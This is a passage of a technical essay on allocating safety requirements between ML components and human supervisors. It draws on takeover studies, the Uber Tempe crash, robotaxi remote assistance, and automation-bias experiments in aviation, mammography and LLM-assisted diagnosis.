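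Another ONR principle is that designers should minimise dependence on human action for keeping a plant safe, and justify how they divide safety actions between people and equipment. According to ONR's report, this principle may be based on the assumption that engineered systems are more reliable than people, which developers may be unable to show for an ML component. Keeping a person as a backup might then be safer, even though it conflicts with the principle. The report adds that such a backup could help to build confidence in the ML, unless incidents are so rare that the person's record provides no useful information.

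Car makers account for the driver through the controllability rating in ISO 26262. C0 covers situations that are controllable in general. At C1, at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90% can, and at C3 fewer than 90% can. A C2 rating can lower the required integrity level even though up to one driver in ten may fail to avoid the harm.

The evidence behind a C2 rating can be weak. As a basic indication, the standard mentions tests in which all 20 participants succeed, and it notes that this result supports a success rate of only about 85% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, supporting 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and supporting 99% takes 299. The ratings also assume that drivers are in a normal condition to drive. A driver who has been reading while the car drove itself may be much less likely to avoid the harm.

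UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a controlled stop. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and the safety argument cannot depend on the driver during that time.

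The regulation gives the driver a fair chance to take over only after the car issues a request, and a detector that misses a pedestrian has no basis for triggering one. Suppose an ML component detects 60% of its dangerous failures early enough to request a takeover, and drivers take over successfully in 95% of those cases. The driver then prevents harm in 57% of all dangerous failures, so the limit on the component's dangerous failure rate can rise by a factor of about 2.3. Even a perfect driver would raise it only by a factor of 2.5, because 40% of the failures never lead to a request.

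### What takeover experiments have measured

Most evidence on drivers taking back control comes from driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they had been using a handheld device or looking away from the road.

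Safety depends on the slowest drivers, and a typical takeover time is a poor guide to how slow they are. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 look generous for a typical driver, but if the average is 2.7 seconds and one driver in 50 takes more than ten, an argument that needs every driver to respond within ten seconds will fail once in 50 requests. Many experiments also stop timing when the driver first steers or brakes, but a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know which lane is free.

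A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022), covered 51 experiments and examined the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Drivers performed worse after other activities, especially ones that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking and handling things. There was weak evidence that shorter notice made takeovers worse. Extra information during the takeover had no clear effect, which counts against using a better display instead of giving drivers more time.

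Continuous supervision is harder to study because the driver gets no signal to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten et al., 2018) tested it with real cars on a track. After about half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, the car failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object even though they were looking at it, so a gaze-monitoring camera would have classified them as attentive. The drivers had been told the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

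Those results imply a conditional failure probability of about 28% for that task, or roughly 19% to 39% allowing for sampling error. If the same probability applied to the site supervisor, it would justify a credit of about 3.5. It probably does not transfer directly, because the objects on the track were visible for several seconds and the drivers had used the system for only half an hour.

Simulator studies have limits that better software cannot remove. Participants are in no physical danger, so they may take risks that they would avoid on a road. They may also concentrate harder because researchers are watching. They know that something will probably happen within the hour, while a driver who last had to intervene four months ago does not expect to intervene soon, and a volunteer cannot spend four months in a simulator. The samples are small, and the results apply only to people and situations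 like those in the study.

### The operator in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, partly because its software failed to correctly identify what it had detected. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, also describes how Uber had divided emergency braking between the car and its operator.

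The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled that system while its own computer was driving, and KQED reported that this was why the car didn't slow down. Disabling the system removed a separate channel that might have worked. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the impact speed in the other three.

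Uber had also restricted its own software. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the preliminary findings, which describe emergency braking as "not enabled while the vehicle is under computer control". According to the final report, when the software detected an emergency, it held back its response for one second so that the car would not brake hard for a false alarm. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, as Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) also noted.

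According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay left 0.2 seconds for the alert and any response to it. The car covers about 3.5 metres in that time at 39 mph, the speed at impact in the preliminary report. Nobody could have taken over successfully on that alert, so the operator's conditional failure probability was 100% for emergencies the software recognised this late.

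The operator had a better chance as a continuous supervisor. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators.

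The operator was partly to blame for not paying attention, but her inattention does not explain why the design depended so heavily on her. Uber had disabled the emergency braking in Volvo's system and held back its own, leaving the task to one person who would rarely need to perform it. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The unit that ran the tests had no formal safety plan. There was no figure to justify the arrangement by showing how often a lone operator would miss a pedestrian that the software had also mishandled.

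The one-second delay addressed a real danger, because a test car can also cause harm by braking hard for obstacles that aren't there. The delay would have been defensible if another channel had protected pedestrians during that second. Instead, Uber reduced the risk from false alarms by requiring more of the operator. After the crash, Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, it would have required much less of the operator, at least in an encounter like this one.

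### Remote helpers for driverless fleets

Driverless taxis and trucks have no one on board to supervise them, but remote staff help in situations the software cannot confidently handle. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote assistance works. Their replies, though self-reported, are the most detailed public evidence so far.

Waymo, which runs the largest of these services, has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, some in the United States and some in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent. But only about 1,200 would be driving at any moment, or 17 per agent, if the fleet's four million miles a week are driven at an average of 20 mph. Both ratios are estimates because Waymo keeps the actual one confidential.

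No one could continuously supervise 17 moving cars, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, its agents do not do so. They answer requests from vehicles, on average within "a matter of seconds". The vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits and usually resolves the question before an agent replies. Waymo says these requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance.

Connection delay has drawn more attention than the time people take to answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the companies' one-way delays, which range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and warns that slow connections could leave agents with outdated information. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres during the 250 milliseconds that Waymo gives for its overseas centres, and 67 metres if an agent takes five seconds to answer. When the agent is giving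 advice, the time taken to answer therefore matters far more than the connection delay. The delay would be much more serious if the agent were steering the car remotely.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla describes allowing such driving on the road. As a last resort, its agents can take direct control when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

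Most of the companies deny that safety depends on the remote person. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, reports a requirement that a truck must remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional describes its remote help as a support, not a failsafe. Zoox says its staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. If these claims are true, the driving system has to meet the whole requirement for avoiding people, and its developers cannot claim any credit for the agents. A collision between a Waymo vehicle and a student pedestrian, which the NTSB is investigating, fits this description because the vehicle braked by itself and an agent called the emergency services afterwards.

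Elsewhere in the replies, the companies give people a larger role in safety. Waymo describes its vehicles' requests for human input when they could confidently proceed as "a helpful safety redundancy". Tesla writes that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Zoox will reduce the number of available taxis if its staff are too busy, which suggests that it needs them at least to keep the service running. A company that leaves people out of its safety argument but also counts them as redundancy must explain which hazard each statement refers to.

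A person who advises a vehicle can also introduce a new hazard. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the findings are preliminary. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the stopped bus.

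All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when the vehicle can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and wait, as Waymo reports one of its vehicles did. But when a vehicle requests an agent's help to determine whether a bus has active signals, it may have no better information with which to reject a wrong answer. Its designers have effectively allocated that judgement to the agent, whether or not they say so in the safety argument.

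Requests may also arrive together. Suppose a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and 1,000 vehicles ask for help within a minute. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents can give 210 answers a minute, and the last vehicle waits almost five minutes. Each vehicle may be safe while it waits, but hundreds of stopped cars could block an ambulance. A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day does not guarantee that help will be available when a shared cause affects the whole fleet.

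The risk from wrong advice depends on how often vehicles send agents questions that matter for safety, how often agents answer them wrongly, and how often the vehicles act on wrong answers. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their agents intervene, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a fleet sends 10,000 such questions a day, agents answer one in 1,000 wrongly, and the vehicles reject nine in ten wrong answers, the fleet would act on one wrong answer a day. Senator Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

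## Automation bias and the evidence for it

A supervisor with enough time and a clear view of the site can still overlook a worker because the vehicle's software didn't mark the worker. This automation bias matters for allocation because it makes people less reliable exactly when the ML component has failed.

### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, divides errors from automation bias into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

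Suppose the supervisor watches the site vehicle's camera images, in which the detector draws a box around each person it finds. The table lists several reasons the supervisor may fail to correct the system, but only the first two are automation bias.

| What goes wrong | Example on the site | Would the supervisor have done better without the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error | The detector draws no box around a worker, and the supervisor, who is looking for boxes, doesn't notice the worker | Yes |
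| Commission error | The display reports a clear path, and the supervisor restarts the vehicle although the worker is visible in the image | Yes |
| Too little time | The worker steps out one second before impact | No |
| Hard case | Dust hides the worker from both the detector and the supervisor | No |
| Rejected advice | After many boxes around traffic cones, the supervisor ignores one around a worker | No, the aid was right |

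A person and a model can both get a case wrong without any automation bias if the case is hard for both. To measure the bias, researchers have to compare how people handle the same cases with and without the model, which many experiments don't do.

Complacency is a related term for monitoring automation too little, often because other work occupies the operator. Researchers distinguish it from automation bias in different ways. Skitka counts a missed event as automation bias if the aid was silent, while Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate missing advice with complacency and wrong advice with automation bias. For allocation, it is more useful to ask which failure of the ML component led to the human error, since a detector's misses can lead to omission errors and its false reports to commission errors.

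### When relying on the system makes sense

People who follow a reliable system often act sensibly. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about X-ray images and is right 99% of the time. The clinician who checks it would be right 90% of the time alone, and the clinician's errors are independent of the model's. They will disagree on about 11% of images, and the model will be right in 92% of those disagreements. If the clinician cannot learn anything more about the image, the best policy is to accept the model's answer.

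The clinician and model together are then wrong on 1% of images, as often as the model alone. A safety case might have assumed that the clinician would catch 90% of the model's errors, leaving one wrong answer in 1,000 images. Instead, the clinician catches none, even though no other available policy would produce fewer wrong answers.

The clinician can restore some protection by getting more information, such as a second scan or a colleague's opinion, after disagreeing with the model. This works only if the clinician forms an independent view of each image, which takes time and will usually match the model's output. The site supervisor can brake on suspicion alone, but has to be watching the path to become suspicious.

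Calling this reliance a "bias" can therefore be unfair to the person. The label fits best when accurate information was clearly visible and easy to check, and some experiments create this situation.

### Simulated flight

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

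After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. This suggests that they adjusted how often they checked the automation based on how reliable it had been so far, and used the attention this freed for other work. The main contrast was between constant and changing reliability, so the results don't show that a more reliable system always makes its operator less watchful.

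In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on a similar task, which Skitka's NASA report describes in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press the correct button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered a red zone, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It was silent at six events and gave a wrong directive at six others. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

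Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong directive, and almost a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. They also steered no better than the students without an aid, so they did not put the attention they saved to good use. The students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types.

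The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it. This is true for the events the aid missed, but Skitka reports that over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses and those without it about 84. The overall score matters to an airline deciding whether to install such an aid, but an engineer who relies on the pilot to catch the aid's misses needs the 41% measured with the aid, and would be badly misled by the 3% measured without it.

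### Radiologists given wrong advice

Student volunteers with a joystick may not behave like professionals, and much of the later evidence comes from doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays). Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers using an early type of computer prompt found fewer of the cancers it failed to mark than readers without prompts.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues repeated this comparison with a commercial AI tool and tracked the readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read a set of mammograms without AI, then read the same set six weeks later with the tool, which marks suspicious regions. The results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, and the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports them in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

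The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers typically missed 29% of these cancers when working alone and 61% when using the AI. A safety case needs this kind of comparison because both figures come from cases in which the AI had failed. The 29% already includes any difficulty the cancers posed for both people and the AI, so the rise to 61% appears to be the effect of automation bias.

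False prompts were expected to make readers give fewer correct all-clears, but the rate rose. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. They may have learned to dismiss weak prompts. But every reader worked without AI first, so they may also have become less willing to call patients back in the second round. That would both raise the rate of correct all-clears and lower cancer detection, so some of the 32-point fall in detection would not be due to automation bias.

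The eye-tracking results suggest that readers kept looking at the images. For the cancers the AI missed, they fixated on image areas 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless, much as drivers on a test track hit an object they were looking at.

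In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fake AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The suggested ratings were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
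|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the experiment did not include reading without AI, so the differences, though large, do not measure how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. If, for example, inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20. A wrong rating also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring ratings lead to the same routine follow-up.

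AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a smaller effect in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. When the researchers first showed radiologists a deliberately wrong AI answer, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%).

### Physicians advised by language models

A language model can back up a wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation, which might make the error harder to reject. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers have, however, tested whether physicians do worse when a language model gives them bad advice.

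*Trust or Verify?*, a registered trial that began in June 2025, randomly assigned physicians to receive ChatGPT suggestions that were either error-free or contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The assessors did not know which group a physician belonged to. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians, who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked on six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult the model. Those exposed to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

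Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who read the flawed advice. But the comparison group received correct advice instead of none, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice. A study of 223 health professionals included a baseline without AI advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since otherwise the participants could have been right at most 10% of the time without help.

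Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected its good advice, or they may not have asked it the right questions.

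Accepting a model's bad advice undermines a safety case that counts on the physician to catch the model's errors. A physician who trusts the model too little and ignores its good advice doesn't undermine that part of the argument, but does remove the protection if the safety case counts on the model to catch the physician's errors.

### What changes the size of the effect

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the rate when radiologists saw the AI's answer first was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment were experienced screening professionals, yet they missed about twice as many of the unmarked cancers as they had without AI. An employer who assigns only senior staff to check a model can therefore expect fewer such errors,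 but still a substantial number.

People monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, as Parasuraman and colleagues also found. If the site supervisor also answers the radio and records deliveries, an engineer cannot rely on a detection rate measured while the supervisor did nothing else. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. This is a problem for oversight in general, since designers often use a model because the task takes a person a long time.

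Rare problems are also easier to miss. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes that about 0.4% of people screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease and that readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. Even if software removed half of the cases as healthy, only 0.8% of the rest would have cancer. In the eye-tracking experiment, 40 of the 60 cases had cancer, so readers had much more reason to keep searching after the AI marked nothing than readers in a screening clinic do.

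The effect of rarity can occur without automation, so it is not automation bias. But it can add to the bias when a supervisor watches a system that seldom fails, because the supervisor already thinks an error is unlikely and the system reports that there is none.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated airline-style cockpit with electronic displays, where they had chances to make both types of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

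When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. This casts doubt on evidence for human oversight that comes from asking operators afterwards whether they checked, because an operator may honestly report a check that never happened.

### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's directives, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

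None of these measures reduced omission errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, or 31%. Only the training about the two types of error reduced commission errors. Participants made them on 43% of the wrong directives after this training, compared with 64% after the normal training. An instruction to verify everything and the reminder on the screen had no significant effect on commission errors.

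The lack of benefit from a second person matters because safety arguments often rely on having one. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss only about 10% of them. The experiment had 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, which should have been enough to detect such a large difference. However, the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which left less attention for the gauges. A second supervisor with no other duties might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

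The training results are less encouraging for the site vehicle because the training reduced only commission errors. The vehicle's main hazard is a person whom the detector misses, which leads to omission errors. In the ChatGPT trial, all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice, but the trial did not test whether they would have done even worse without the course.

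### Explanations and confidence displays

Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI produced a larger improvement in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the share of wrong answers that radiologists followed fell from 36% to 18% with the heatmaps. The adjusted analysis suggests a smaller benefit, because its odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce 36% only to about 24%.

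*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes from other recent data that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The effect probably depends largely on whether the explanation helps the user detect a mistake. For example, a heatmap centred on a harmless fold of skin may show why the AI raised a false alarm, but if the AI has missed a tumour, the map may not draw attention to it.

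Pesapane and colleagues also tested having radiologists give their own reading before seeing the AI's answer. When that answer was wrong, the radiologists changed a correct reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%), AuntMinnieEurope reports. That is close to the 36% who followed the AI when they saw its answer first, although the two rates measure slightly different things. Deciding first offers little protection if the person can then revise the answer freely, but it does leave a record of the disagreement, which the hospital could use to trigger a second opinion.

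The randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a confidence display with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

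This is promising, but besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light worked as a second channel, because its rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. The benefit will shrink if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as experiments on language models suggest they do. Other models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes naturally. When all the models are wrong, the physician may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and trust the diagnosis even more.

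### How far the laboratory results apply

Some studies find that people do better with AI overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and distinguished cancer from healthy cases more accurately with an approved AI tool than without it. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy on the cases the researchers had not manipulated rose from 86% without AI to 90% with AI and heatmaps. These results count against a general claim that AI makes doctors worse, but they are compatible with strong automation bias, because correct advice can help in many cases while wrong advice harms in a few.

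A more direct challenge comes from a trial in real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. They did little better than chance at telling from the clinical notes which physicians had received its help, and found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

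It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how physicians respond when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot's assessments usually match what a physician would have concluded alone, notes written with and without the chatbot will look alike even if some physicians have stopped checking. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have had to examine the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

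Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by including many mistakes. In Skitka's experiment with students, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and half of the recommendations in the nudge trial contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures from Dratsch and colleagues cannot be generalized directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Its own simulation used live conversations and also found a sign of overreliance.

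It isn't clear whether these artificial conditions make the bias look larger or smaller than it is in service. Researchers may choose errors that are unusually hard to spot, which would exaggerate the bias. But participants expect something to go wrong, as they do in driving simulators, and may check more than a real supervisor would, which would understate it.

An experiment with realistic failure rates would be extremely slow. Each of Skitka's students faced six missed events in just over an hour. If the site vehicle's detector misses one person every 100 hours, a single supervisor would need 600 hours to face the same number.

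## Putting automation bias into the allocation

To divide a requirement between an ML component and the person who checks it, engineers need to know how often an error gets past both. Suppose a model errs on 100 of 10,000 images, and the person who checks them overlooks 30 of those 100 errors. Then 30 errors get through, or 0.3% of all images. This is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the person overlooks:

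P(error gets through) = P(component errs) × P(person misses the error, given that the component erred).

The second factor is the person's conditional failure probability, so it already allows for cases that are hard for both.

### Which human error rate to use

The formula needs the share of people missed by the detector that the supervisor also overlooks while using the detector's display, rather than the supervisor's unaided miss rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site supervisor watching the camera images without the detector's boxes overlooks 10% of the people in the vehicle's path. Most of those people are easy to see, but the ones the detector misses are often hard to see, and the supervisor might overlook 30% of them without the boxes. With the boxes on the display, the supervisor searches less carefully and overlooks 60% of them, so 60% is the value that belongs in the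 formula. The rise from 10% to 30% comes from encounters that are hard for both the supervisor and the detector, and the rise from 30% to 60% is automation bias.

In the eye-tracking experiment on mammograms, an engineer who had tested the readers on exactly the right cases, but without the AI, would have predicted fewer than half as many missed cancers as there were with the AI.

A person can also overrule a correct output. If the component misses a hazard with probability p, the person overlooks such a miss with probability m, and the person wrongly overrules a correct detection with probability v, then

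P(hazard missed) = p × m + (1 − p) × v.

The site supervisor can press the brake but cannot release it, so v is zero. If the supervisor could cancel a stop and wrongly did so once in 10,000 encounters, that alone would cause about ten failures per 100,000 encounters, ten times the vehicle's limit.

False alarms follow the same rule. The rate of needless actions is the component's false-alarm rate multiplied by the chance that the person accepts a false alarm, plus the rate of needless actions the person initiates. A radiologist has time to dismiss a mark on healthy tissue, so a screening tool's false-alarm limit can be loosened somewhat. The site vehicle brakes before its supervisor can object, so the supervisor's presence doesn't loosen the detector's limit. If the supervisor also brakes needlessly once in 200 hours, that uses half of the site's allowance of one needless stop in 100 hours.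 The detector and the radar then share the other half, and the limit for each tightens from one false stop in 200 hours to one in 400.

### The site vehicle's final target

The radar fails in 20% of the encounters in which the detector has missed someone. The supervisor matters only when both the detector and the radar have missed the person, so the supervisor's miss rate must be the rate for those encounters. To get the detector's limit, engineers divide the vehicle's limit of one failure in 100,000 by 20% and then by the supervisor's miss rate. All the inputs are illustrative.

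| Supervisor's assumed miss rate | Detector may miss | Failure-free encounters needed | Vehicle failures per 100,000 if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| 60% | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 1 |
| 100% (no credit) | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.6 |

At 100 encounters a day, assuming the supervisor misses 10% shortens the test from 600 days to 60. If the supervisor actually misses 60%, the vehicle fails six times as often as allowed, and testing the detector won't show this because the detector meets its target. Using the correct 60% still shortens the 600-day test by 240 days.

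In the earlier example, 30% of the detector's misses left the supervisor too little time to react. If the same is true when the radar has also failed, even a perfect supervisor has a miss rate of 30%, so a rate of 10% is impossible. A supervisor who also overlooks 43% of the remaining people, about the share of unannounced events that students missed in Skitka's first experiment, has a total miss rate of 60%.

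### When a better model weakens its checker

The two factors in the formula can affect each other. Suppose developers improve a model so that its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The checker now meets errors less often and trusts the model more, and the errors that remain are harder to spot. If the share of errors that the checker misses rises from 30% to 70%, then

before: 1% × 30% = 0.3%

after: 0.1% × 70% = 0.07%.

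The model has improved tenfold, but the system only about fourfold. These numbers are again illustrative. An engineer who kept the old 30% would claim a system error rate of 0.03%, less than half the true rate. To reach 0.03% with the less watchful checker, the developers would have to reduce the model's error rate about 23-fold rather than tenfold.

A small improvement in the model could even make the system worse. If the model's error rate falls only from 1% to 0.8% and the checker's miss rate rises from 30% to 45%, the system's error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.36%. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 30% can grow by a factor of at most about 3.3. If the model's error rate falls by more than that factor, the system's error rate must fall too.

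### How breast screening divides the work

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how people and AI work together, because researchers can follow large numbers of women and find out later who had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements (arbitration). What the AI must guarantee depends on where it enters this process.

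| Workflow | If the AI misses a cancer | What the AI must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image during reading | Readers see no mark and may search less carefully | Few misses, given how readers perform with the marks |
| Prompt after the reader's own verdict | The reader's verdict stands | Few false prompts |
| Triage to one or two readers | One person reads the image instead of two | Few cancers among the low scores |
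| Triage without any reader for low scores | Nobody looks at the image | The whole requirement on misses for those images |
| Independent second reader with arbitration | The first reader can still flag the case | Detection of cancers the first reader misses, with few false recalls |

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for triage and also marked the images. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, with the AI's marks visible at 8 and 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to either this kind of screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

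The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a 20% increase, the trial's margin, but does not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a finding.

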